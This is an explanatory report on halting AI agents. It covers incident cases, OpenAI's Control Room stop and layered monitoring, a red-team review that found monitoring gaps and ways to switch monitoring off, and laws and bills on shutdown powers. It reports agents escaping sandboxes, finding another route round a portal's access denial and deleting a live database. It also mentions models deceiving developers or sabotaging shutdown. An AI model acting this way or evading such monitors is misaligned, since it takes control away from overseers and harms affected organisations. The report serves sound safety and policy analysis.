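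The agent bypassed the portal's limit. OpenAI seems to have had no check that would stop the agent when the portal refused it access. The harness could have had a rule against trying another route to the same files after an outside system returns "access denied". Such a rule would sometimes block legitimate work, since many sites offer the same document in two places, but the agent could ask a person in those cases.

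The incident also shows that handing over to a person after a halt is not always enough, because that person normally works for the agent's owner. If an agent has entered another organisation's system, the record must also quickly reach someone there who will act on it.

### Two cars whose fallback was the problem

A fallback is what a system does when it can't continue normally, and in a driverless car it has to work in traffic. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too, then stopped. The Cruise car's software was designed to pull over after some collisions and stay in place after others.

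According to Cruise's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), seriously injuring her, and then stopped by itself. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash.

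Pulling over is a sensible rule when a damaged car is blocking traffic. Here the program followed the rule correctly but acted on a false input, much as the invoice agent's check would approve a payment to a fraudster's account that is on file. The car was in a safer state before its fallback began, because it was standing still. A fallback that involves movement therefore needs its own check that movement is safe, and should do nothing if the sensors can't establish that.

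On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stood still long enough to worsen the congestion. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before they cross. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo paused its service and later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

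The cars in this incident followed their rules but referred too many cases to people. The number had been manageable when Waymo had fewer cars and the traffic lights failed one at a time. An office agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a clerk can review ten unusual invoices an hour, and a change in a supplier's software makes sixty an hour look unusual. After eight hours, 400 invoices are waiting. The delay is harmless for most of them, but the clerk may start approving them unread. An envelope that refers cases to people needs an estimate of how many will arrive on a bad day and a safe place for them to wait.

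### How to find each fault earlier

Most of these incidents involve more than one fault. The Replit deletion, for example, could also count as a missing limit, because nothing separated the development database from the live one. Distinguishing the faults is still useful because each requires a different test.

| Fault | Where it occurred | How to find it before an incident |
|---|---|---|
| No limit set | Notes between agents on OpenAI's package server | List everything the agent's credentials allow and look for uses nobody intended |
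| Limit stated but not enforced | Replit's code freeze; Yue's instruction to wait | Request a forbidden action in a test copy and see whether it takes effect |
| Limit enforced but wrong | Cruise's pull-over; Waymo's requests for confirmation | Simulate rare situations, including many at once |
| Limit enforced but overcome | The speedrun submission; Hugging Face; the Medicare portal | Set a capable, persistent agent against the limit, and repeat this for each new model |

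The first two tests take little effort, and a company can run them before it gives an agent any real access. They would also catch mistaken beliefs about a limit. According to the TechRadar article, in several of Anthropic's incidents the company had told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. One attempt to open an outside website would have revealed the connection.

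Tests of the other two faults can never be complete, because engineers can't simulate every kind of collision and an agent that fails to escape in a week of testing may succeed later. For these faults a company depends more on its halt. The halts in these incidents were often slow because people missed a signal or didn't act on it, which a better envelope wouldn't have solved. Hugging Face responded quickly because a system sorted its alerts automatically. But the company has since made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response somewhat.

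### What never reaches a case report

Published incident reports show that a particular failure can happen, and often why, but they can't establish how well limits work in general because they leave out the attempts that limits stopped. When a check stops an agent from deleting a database, it leaves a line in a log, and nobody publishes a report. Five published failures could come from fifty dangerous attempts, a failure rate of one in ten, or from five million, a rate of one in a million, and the reports would look the same.

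Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents, but such a collection also leaves out cases where a stop worked early enough to prevent an incident.

Many failures are also missing from the public record. The TechRadar article counts about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, while its author's own tally has more than 80. The Medicare breach became known only because OpenAI reviewed old runs. Even a widely shared story can take months to enter the record. Yue wrote about her inbox on 23 February, but the AI Incident Database's editors created the entry for it, *Incident 1542* (2026), on 18 June. The entry's only source is one news article.

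The people who write incident reports usually have something at stake. OpenAI decided which details of its own incidents to publish, although outside investigators examined part of the Hugging Face case. Cruise's first crash reports to the federal regulator left out that the car had dragged the woman, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. A report can be accurate and still omit the detail that matters most for designing a stop. US agencies have since published guidance on how AI developers should handle such incidents.

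Investigations of failures occasionally also record limits that held. According to OpenAI's technical report, its network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, though the agent later found another way out. Hugging Face's systems also denied another agent access to a wider set of stored secrets. Investigators recorded these blocked attempts only because they were reconstructing a break-in that had succeeded elsewhere.

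## Data from running systems, incident counts and surveys

Companies that operate agents have records of the uneventful runs and blocked attempts that case reports leave out, and some published a few figures in 2026. Most of these figures are about how fast a company can stop its agents and how much of their activity it monitors.

### Stopping a job by withholding model output

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a system for stopping research jobs such as training runs and evaluations. It acts on the inference engines, the programs that run the models and produce their output. An agent needs new output from its model to choose each next action, so it can't get far without any. The stop works as follows:

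1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run) for any job that involves agents.
2. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
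3. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring program sends Control Room an order with that identifier.
4. From then on, the engines refuse the job's requests, whichever model or engine it tries. Other jobs continue normally.

OpenAI chose this layer because all research output passes through very few inference programs, whereas researchers write their own code for each job and change it often. A bug in an experiment therefore can't disable the stop. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* adds that OpenAI continuously scans for engines started without the check. Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, every research job loses its model output until it recovers.

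The stop takes up to 35 seconds from the order to the last output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes this delay to a cache that handles the large number of authorisation requests. Presumably an engine can rely on a recent approval for a short time instead of checking again. That would be a mild form of the problem with the trading order that passed under an outdated limit. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

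CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that cutting off the output may leave the underlying process running. If the agent has already started a script that copies files, the script can finish, and any message it has sent stays sent. Control Room performs the first step of a safe halt by refusing new actions. Other systems have to revoke credentials and settle in-flight actions.

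The 35-second figure rests on OpenAI's own statement. According to CIOL, the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the stop or how many false alerts have triggered it. The system covers only research, since OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it offers to customers. Clubic reports that when OpenAI announced the system, the block applied to experiments with the most advanced models, and the rest of research was to follow within days.

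### What an agent does before it stops

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. By then the agent may have been doing harm for some time, because someone or something first had to notice the problem and decide to act. The number of actions the agent takes in the meantime is:

N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)

Here r is the number of actions per second, and the three times are how long it takes to detect the problem, decide on a stop and make the stop effective. At two actions a second, a stop latency of 35 seconds alone allows 70 actions. If many agents are running, r is their combined rate, so 1,200 agents that each act once a minute take 20 actions a second, or 700 in 35 seconds.

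An incident from September 2026 gives realistic values for the other two times. An agent in training used a weakness in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen, and staff were confused about whether the run should stop. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

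The table applies these times to an imaginary agent that takes two actions a second. The real one may have been much slower.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to decide | Stop latency | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop latency alone | 0 | 0 | 35 seconds | 70 |
| The monitor orders the stop itself | 15 minutes | 0 | 35 seconds | 1,870 |
| A person orders it on opening the alert | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | 2,230 |
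| The September run | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours, including the stop | – | 19,800 |

In September the decision took much longer than the detection. Once a company automates the decision, detection takes up 900 of the remaining 935 seconds in the second row. Reducing Control Room's latency to zero would then prevent only 70 of 1,870 actions. Detection also takes most of the time whenever nobody is watching, as in the Medicare breach, which went unnoticed for 54 days. Control Room's 35-second latency is an engineering achievement if the figure is right, but latency at that step was probably never the main problem.

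A halt can't prevent or undo the N actions, so the envelope has to limit the harm they can do. The invoice agent's daily cap works well against a burst of 70 payments, but it resets every morning. A fraud that went unnoticed for 54 days, or about 38 working days, could still cost around 760,000 euros.

Delay can help where a cap doesn't. If the harness holds every payment for longer than t_detect + t_decide + t_stop before sending it to the bank, a halt can cancel all the harmful payments before any money leaves. With the September times, the hold would need to be a little under three hours. Most invoices can wait that long, and many can wait a day. The same hold would make a customer-service agent close to useless, so delays work best for actions that are irreversible and not urgent.

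### How long detection takes

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring that lead up to a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the first three. Activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, first screen the traffic using little compute. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If it flags something, an investigating agent examines the wider record and can run code to test the evidence.

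The probes pass most activity without further review, but OpenAI sends a random 5% of what they pass to the reviewer, which allows an estimate of how many problems the probes miss. For example, if they passed a million pieces of activity and the reviewer found three problems in the 50,000 it sampled, there would be about 60 in the whole million. The estimate includes only problems the reviewer recognises, so the true number could be higher. Training runs of the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go directly to the reviewer.

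For this traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. A long-running agent can work for hours within one turn, so an early harmful action may go unreviewed for a long time. OpenAI is moving to reviews at least every 30 minutes.

The effect of the interval is easy to calculate for a problem that continues until someone notices it. Let T be the time between checks and p the chance that a check catches the problem. A problem that begins at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the first check. If each check has the same independent chance of catching it, the average time to detection is:

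t_detect = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

A reviewer that checks every 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of catching a problem at each check takes about 18 minutes on average to catch it. With a 50% chance, the average is 45 minutes, long enough for an agent at two actions a second to take 5,400 actions. The actual averages are probably longer, because a reviewer that accepts an agent's explanation once is likely to accept it again.

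More frequent checks would shorten the wait, but monitoring already takes a lot of computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. A company with less at stake may prefer to check most actions with fixed rules, which need little computing, and have a model review the few that could do serious damage.

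How fast a response must be depends on how soon serious harm would occur. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A decision as slow as the one in September would still have come in time, but another attack might take only minutes.

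### Activity that no monitor reads

The formula for detection time assumes that the monitor covers the activity. For activity it does not cover, p is zero and the harm continues until the task ends or someone notices it by other means, so coverage matters at least as much as speed.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) provides the best outside evidence on coverage. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, they examined how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

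For agents running inside OpenAI on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong, the two evaluators estimated that about 75% to 94% of traffic was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). This figure covers traffic through the Responses API, an interface that lets programs send requests to OpenAI's models (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). The estimate is very uncertain in both directions. For Codex, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible.

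At 75% to 94% coverage, between 60,000 and 250,000 of every million requests would have been outside the monitor's reach, compared with 8,000 for Codex. Coverage is probably higher for Codex because it is a single product with one harness, while researchers build many kinds of software on the general interface. OpenAI gave a similar reason for putting Control Room's stop in the inference engines.

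Monitoring can also miss problems in eligible activity. If 85% of activity is eligible and the monitor detects 90% of the problems in it, it catches 76.5% of all problems, provided they are spread evenly across all activity. An agent trying to avoid attention would favour unmonitored routes, so even a small gap in coverage could contain a large share of the worst behaviour.

Rein and Kaufman also looked for ways to defeat the monitoring where it did apply. They found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They also found that Codex agents could, in principle, bypass their restrictions and take any action open to the user running them. An agent that did so would have the same envelope as its user. CNA's report doesn't mention any agent having done any of these things.

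This is strong evidence that the gaps existed, since the two evaluators could inspect the system. It is weaker evidence about the system now, because they assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and earlier, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the patches. Business Today reports that OpenAI now monitors all training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, along with internal Codex use.

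Outsiders also can't check the estimates in detail. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. They said they expected later evaluations to be more transparent. Still, these estimates have had more outside scrutiny than any other operating figure discussed here.

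### How often people approve or interrupt

Outside laboratories, the person using the agent is often the one monitoring it. Anthropic's 2026 data on Claude Code suggest that people change how they supervise it as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

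The two trends are consistent, because users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it runs and so have less reason to interrupt, while users who approve everything in advance have to watch and step in. In the exposure formula, reviewing each action before it runs keeps N at zero for that action, if the person judges it correctly. With automatic approval, N depends on how often the user looks at the screen. If the user checks every ten minutes, a problem goes unnoticed for five minutes on average, and the user then still has to understand it.

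Interruptions are a poor measure of danger, however. A developer may interrupt because the agent misunderstood the task, chose a clumsy solution or was taking too long. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could mean that experienced users supervise better, or that they give the agent harder work. It doesn't show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

High approval rates are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. That rate may be about right if nearly all the requested actions were harmless, but users who click "allow" without reading would produce a similar figure. A company could check whether users are reading the requests by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any reader should refuse, and counting how many people approve it. For the invoice agent, the test might be a request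 to pay an invented supplier, with the harness set never to send the payment.

If most approval requests are routine, it makes sense to require fewer of them. Anthropic examined tool calls made through its public API, and its model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, the 70 actions that fit into 35 seconds would include fewer than one irreversible action on average, and the 19,800 actions in the September example would include about 158. This rate comes from ordinary use, and an agent under attack could easily have a much higher one. Still, the low rate suggests that a person could review most irreversible actions without approving everything else.

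### Counting incidents

Perez studied how often anyone stopped a harmful AI system. He started with about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories coded these independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. The analysis found no stop in roughly 80% of the retained incidents (about 970).

The analysis also identified what was missing where a stop had been possible but nobody made one. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, while for physical harms and for agents it was mostly the technical capacity. Yue, for example, had an undisputed right to stop the agent working on her inbox, but the orders she sent from her phone didn't work. A new legal power to stop agents would therefore often achieve little without a mechanism to carry out the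 stop.

The fixed protocol helps by preventing researchers from adjusting the categories after seeing the results. Using two models as coders also helps, but models from different laboratories are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. If a news report doesn't mention that someone switched a system off, both may record that nobody did.

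The 80% is also not a failure rate for stop mechanisms, because it includes cases in which nobody tried to stop anything. The collection covers AI harm in general, so a finding about all 1,213 incidents is weak evidence about agents specifically. The breakdown of what was missing is more useful to someone designing an agent than the overall percentage.

Perez's collection doesn't show how many uses of AI went well, so it can't give an incident rate. One reported laboratory figure, six incidents in about 141,000 evaluations, gives a rate of roughly one in 23,500, or 0.004%. With so few incidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, assuming the incidents were independent. They may not have been, since a single wrong setting can affect many runs.

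This rate and Perez's 80% could both be accurate, because Perez measured how often a stop was absent once harm had occurred, whereas the laboratory figure is how often an incident occurred. Even a low rate can produce many incidents at scale. A company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a day at one in 23,500 would have about four incidents every day, and without a stop, each could continue for a long time.

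Incident rates in evaluations may also be higher or lower than in ordinary work. Some evaluations deliberately tempt the agent to misbehave or remove its safeguards, which would raise the rate. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both the models' awareness of being evaluated and the external validity of its fixed evaluations (how far their results carry over to real use). Any count also includes only the incidents that someone found, so a laboratory that searches its old runs more thoroughly will report a higher rate without having become less safe.

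To judge an envelope, one would want to know how many forbidden actions agents attempted, how many the checks blocked, and how many took effect anyway. If a company recorded 1,000 blocked attempts and later found five that had got through, its envelope stopped 99.5% of the attempts it knew about. The blocked attempts should already be in the enforcement point's log. Those that got through are harder to find because they look like permitted actions until someone notices the damage.

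### Surveys

Surveys reach many more companies than any audit, but they mostly record what people believe about their own systems. Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and AI agents, reports that only 6% of firms can revoke an agent's access everywhere within an hour. A low figure is plausible, since an agent may hold keys for many services and few companies have a complete list of them. But Gravitee has a commercial interest in a worrying result, so the 6% is better treated as a sign that the problem is common than as an estimate of its extent.

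Respondents could be wrong in either direction. A manager may be confident of revoking everything within an hour but not know about a key that a developer copied into a script last year. Another may say no because the company has never tried, although its systems would allow it. Even an hour is a long time under the exposure formula, since an agent taking two actions a second would take 7,200 in that time.

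A company can run a drill to measure how long its agent takes to stop, rather than guess. It would give a test agent harmless tasks, order a stop at an unannounced moment, and then check the logs of every connected service for the last request accepted with the agent's credentials. For the invoice agent, that means checking the bank and the ledger separately, because the bank might accept the old key for several minutes after the harness reports that the agent has stopped.

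## What laws and official guidance require

A company that runs agents usually has no legal duty to be able to stop them. A complete rule would specify who may stop an agent, what evidence they need, what counts as a safe state, what must be preserved, and when work may resume. Existing laws cover at most the first two. American guidance from October 2026 covers more, but it is voluntary.

### Seven binding laws out of forty texts

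Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He looked for three kinds of binding rule: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the means of stopping. Only seven of the forty contain any of these:

| Law | Who can order or carry out the stop | Ground for stopping | What stops |
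|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company using the system; authorities can order it off the market | Reason to think the system may pose a risk | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | A finding that the operator broke its safety duties | The service |
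| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developer, provider or state agency | A serious incident | The running system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Provider, then regulators | Illegal content; refusal to correct it | The content, then the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Provider, then regulators | A major security threat; refusal to correct problems | The service |
| California AI Transparency Act | Provider | A licensee has disabled the labelling of AI content | That licensee's use |

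Only three of the seven laws provide for halting a system while it is running. The California law is not one of them. It requires a provider to revoke one customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The laws cover the other three points even less. Only the EU law mentions a safe state, and only China's 2026 measures require a provider to store records when it stops a service. None of the forty texts specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence.

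The older Korean act has the clearest trigger, imminent harm to life or body, because it doesn't depend on the operator's judgement. Perez still doubts that the act would work in an emergency. Any agency head can send the request to another agency, the provider or the user, so it's unclear who has to act.

The survey is probably not exhaustive, and it excludes laws about activities that merely use AI, such as the vehicle codes that let a state suspend a driverless-car permit. There are therefore more than seven legal powers to stop an AI system, though few of the missing ones would apply to an office agent.

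The other 33 texts include the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which set conditions for delaying or withholding the development or release of a model but make no commitment about stopping one that is already running. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both if lives are in imminent danger. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to interrupt the model.

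### The EU's "halt in a safe state"

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, so if it covered the invoice agent, a button that ended the process in the middle of a payment might satisfy its wording. Perez points out that whether a stop is safe depends on which part of the system someone stops and what they preserve at each step, and the Act covers neither.

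Companies can also lack the evidence they need to decide on a stop. A company using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. But the provider writes those instructions, and the company usually can't inspect the model. After suspending the system, the company must notify the provider and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. No authority can order anyone to press the stop button, though authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

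Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. If a recruitment firm puts its own name on another company's screening agent and sells it, the firm becomes the provider under the Act, even though the original developer may still operate the model. The developer owes the firm information and reasonable technical access, but these duties are meant for proving compliance, and Perez finds nothing in them about stopping the system.

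Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, systems should have operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", which is close to an action envelope. This describes what an agent needs better than the stop button does, but a recital only explains the law and creates no legal duty.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including the requirement that providers build in a stop button. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

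### The American practices of October 2026

The most useful official text for someone designing a halt is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST published these ten voluntary practices on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The text refers to AI as "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

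The first practice describes much of an action envelope. Agents should have only the access their task requires and, where possible, should reach only the network addresses on a strict allowlist, through a monitored gateway. They should run on single-use infrastructure and communicate with each other only through intended channels. Operators should write a control policy with planned responses to defined scenarios, and build software that enforces it automatically. They should also expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities often. The text lists clear instructions to the agent as a separate measure, not as a substitute for technical limits.

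The practices let operators decide who may stop an agent and on what evidence, but operators should set the rules in advance. According to The Vanguard USA, they should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, for control failures, and for monitors that go down or have been tampered with. Under the last of these, an agent would have to stop when nobody can see what it is doing, which applies the fail-closed principle to monitoring. A monitoring fault would then interrupt harmless work too, which is acceptable when testing a dangerous model but expensive for a customer-service agent.

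The response should go beyond the agent that caused the alarm. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review describes automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials and rebuilding environments. Operators should also remove hidden channels and other routes an agent could use to return. The text does not define a safe state. It focuses on containing the agent, so the finance office would need its own procedure for payments already sent.

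The list of things to preserve is much longer than anything in the binding laws:

- The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and intermediate versions saved during training.
- The environment the agent worked in, with its sandbox and network logs.
- Time-stamped, tamper-resistant records of the agent's actions and written reasoning.
- Tool calls and other actions that the controls rejected.

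Rejected actions show what the agent was attempting, but they are easy to overlook because they did no harm. Keeping every record may conflict with privacy rules and with a company's schedule for deleting data, so the law firm advises companies to resolve any conflict before an incident.

Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified copies, fix the flaws the agent exploited, and check that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. They can do this by replaying it, but a control that catches the recorded sequence may still miss a slightly different one. Operators should record what risk they accept by resuming, and senior leaders must be satisfied with that risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder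 to detect later. Older research on what agents learn from interruptions addresses a similar concern.

### Incidents that attackers cause

The practices apply to a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. An action counts as instructed if any adversary directed it, so NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as the primary cause of a control incident.

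Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster 5,000 euros. The payment is a control incident if the agent found its own way around a payment limit to finish its work, but not if an instruction hidden in an email caused the payment, even though the company loses the same amount in both cases.

The distinction matters because responders need to look for the attacker when an instruction was injected, while an agent that departs from its task unprompted may do it again with no attacker present. Existing cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update of its core incident guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

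However, whoever stops the agent often won't know the cause yet. A company with separate procedures for prompt injections and uninstructed actions would have to do part of the investigation before choosing one. It seems safer to use the same halt for both and classify the incident afterwards.

A security executive writing in TechRadar criticises the exclusion and a gap in the monitoring. The practices call for monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but leave out identity, the accounts, keys and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. Identity records are valuable because the service receiving the request writes them, where the agent cannot reach them. For the invoice agent, they would be the bank's log of payments made with the agent's key. The executive's company sells security services, but the criticism seems right for agents in ordinary business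 use.

The practices are voluntary, but the law firm expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If courts and insurers use them that way, a company that never tested its shutdown mechanism could find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law that gives anyone the power to stop a running AI system. These were the main proposals in the autumn of 2026:

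| Bill | What it would do about stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make large developers keep the means to stop their models; let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so | Introduced in the House on 23 July; referred to a subcommittee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the US; leave its use to the companies | A senator blocked a fast-track request on 16 September |
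| FRONTIER Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House in July; sponsor hoped for a November hearing |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Ask NIST for ways to discover, track and control agents | Announced on 9 September; not yet introduced a week later |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the last two. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of the four aimed specifically at agents. Under it, NIST would write guidelines on how to verify who built an agent and decide whether its actions fall under accepted uses, which is closer to an action envelope than to a kill switch. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a possible floor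 vote in December.

The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed requirements. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down. The government would order the company to act rather than operate a switch itself, and could then verify compliance through audits and inspections.

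The bill addresses the five points better than any law in force. It specifies who gives the shutdown order and lists the grounds, which include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct. The grounds also include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. But the bill doesn't specify the sequence in which to apply its measures, and Perez finds no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for resuming.

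Perez also objects that the bill responds to completed incidents rather than imminent harm. The objection seems slightly harsh, because sabotaging a shutdown instruction would count as an incident even if nobody had been hurt yet.

### The case for compulsory shutdown powers

Under voluntary rules, the company that decides whether to stop a model also loses revenue by stopping it. It usually knows the most about the model too, so outsiders have little basis for disagreeing. Perez therefore wants a legal duty to maintain the means of stopping, and wants regulators and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence.

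His incident data give this some support. In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system lacked a stop that was possible, the gap was technical, and a legal duty could require companies to close it. However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the data don't establish much about agents in offices.

In June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, citing a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

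The government could already get a model switched off without a kill-switch law, but it lacked a narrow way to do it and a procedure for deciding whether to do it. A law requiring companies to be able to suspend particular users or capabilities might have made this shutdown much narrower.

### Services that depend on the model

The most common objection is that many services rely on the same model and would fail if it were shut down. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for checking prescriptions. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and that the bill's sponsor, Senator John Kennedy, rejected this as a delay.

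The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds exclude small developers. Any order under the Act would have to be proportionate, so officials might first order a company to disable one capability. The company could also have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

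Switching an agent to another model isn't automatically safe, because people tested the agent's limits with the old model. If the provider stops responding, the harness has to resolve any payment in progress without a model. A company that depends on an outside model should test what happens then, whether or not Congress passes a law.

Better monitoring would also make halts less disruptive. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in its guidance on AI incidents that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than necessary. If logs show that only one agent is affected, the organisation doesn't have to switch off the model for everyone.

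### Copies beyond one provider's reach

A stop order to one developer doesn't reach copies of a model running elsewhere. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, compares a universal kill switch to shutting down the internet globally. He thinks companies should control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. Other security specialists in the article recommend giving each agent its own identity, with permissions that the company can revoke.

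This is sensible advice, but local controls can't stop an agent that is attacking from someone else's computers. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system: the model itself, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different companies often control these, and none of the laws he surveyed provides for halting a system at several of them at once. He proposes emergency powers over cloud providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry agents' requests to tools. Researchers have also proposed processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. These processors would stop by default, much as a single agent does when its permissions expire, but whoever controlled the renewals would have great power over ordinary computing.

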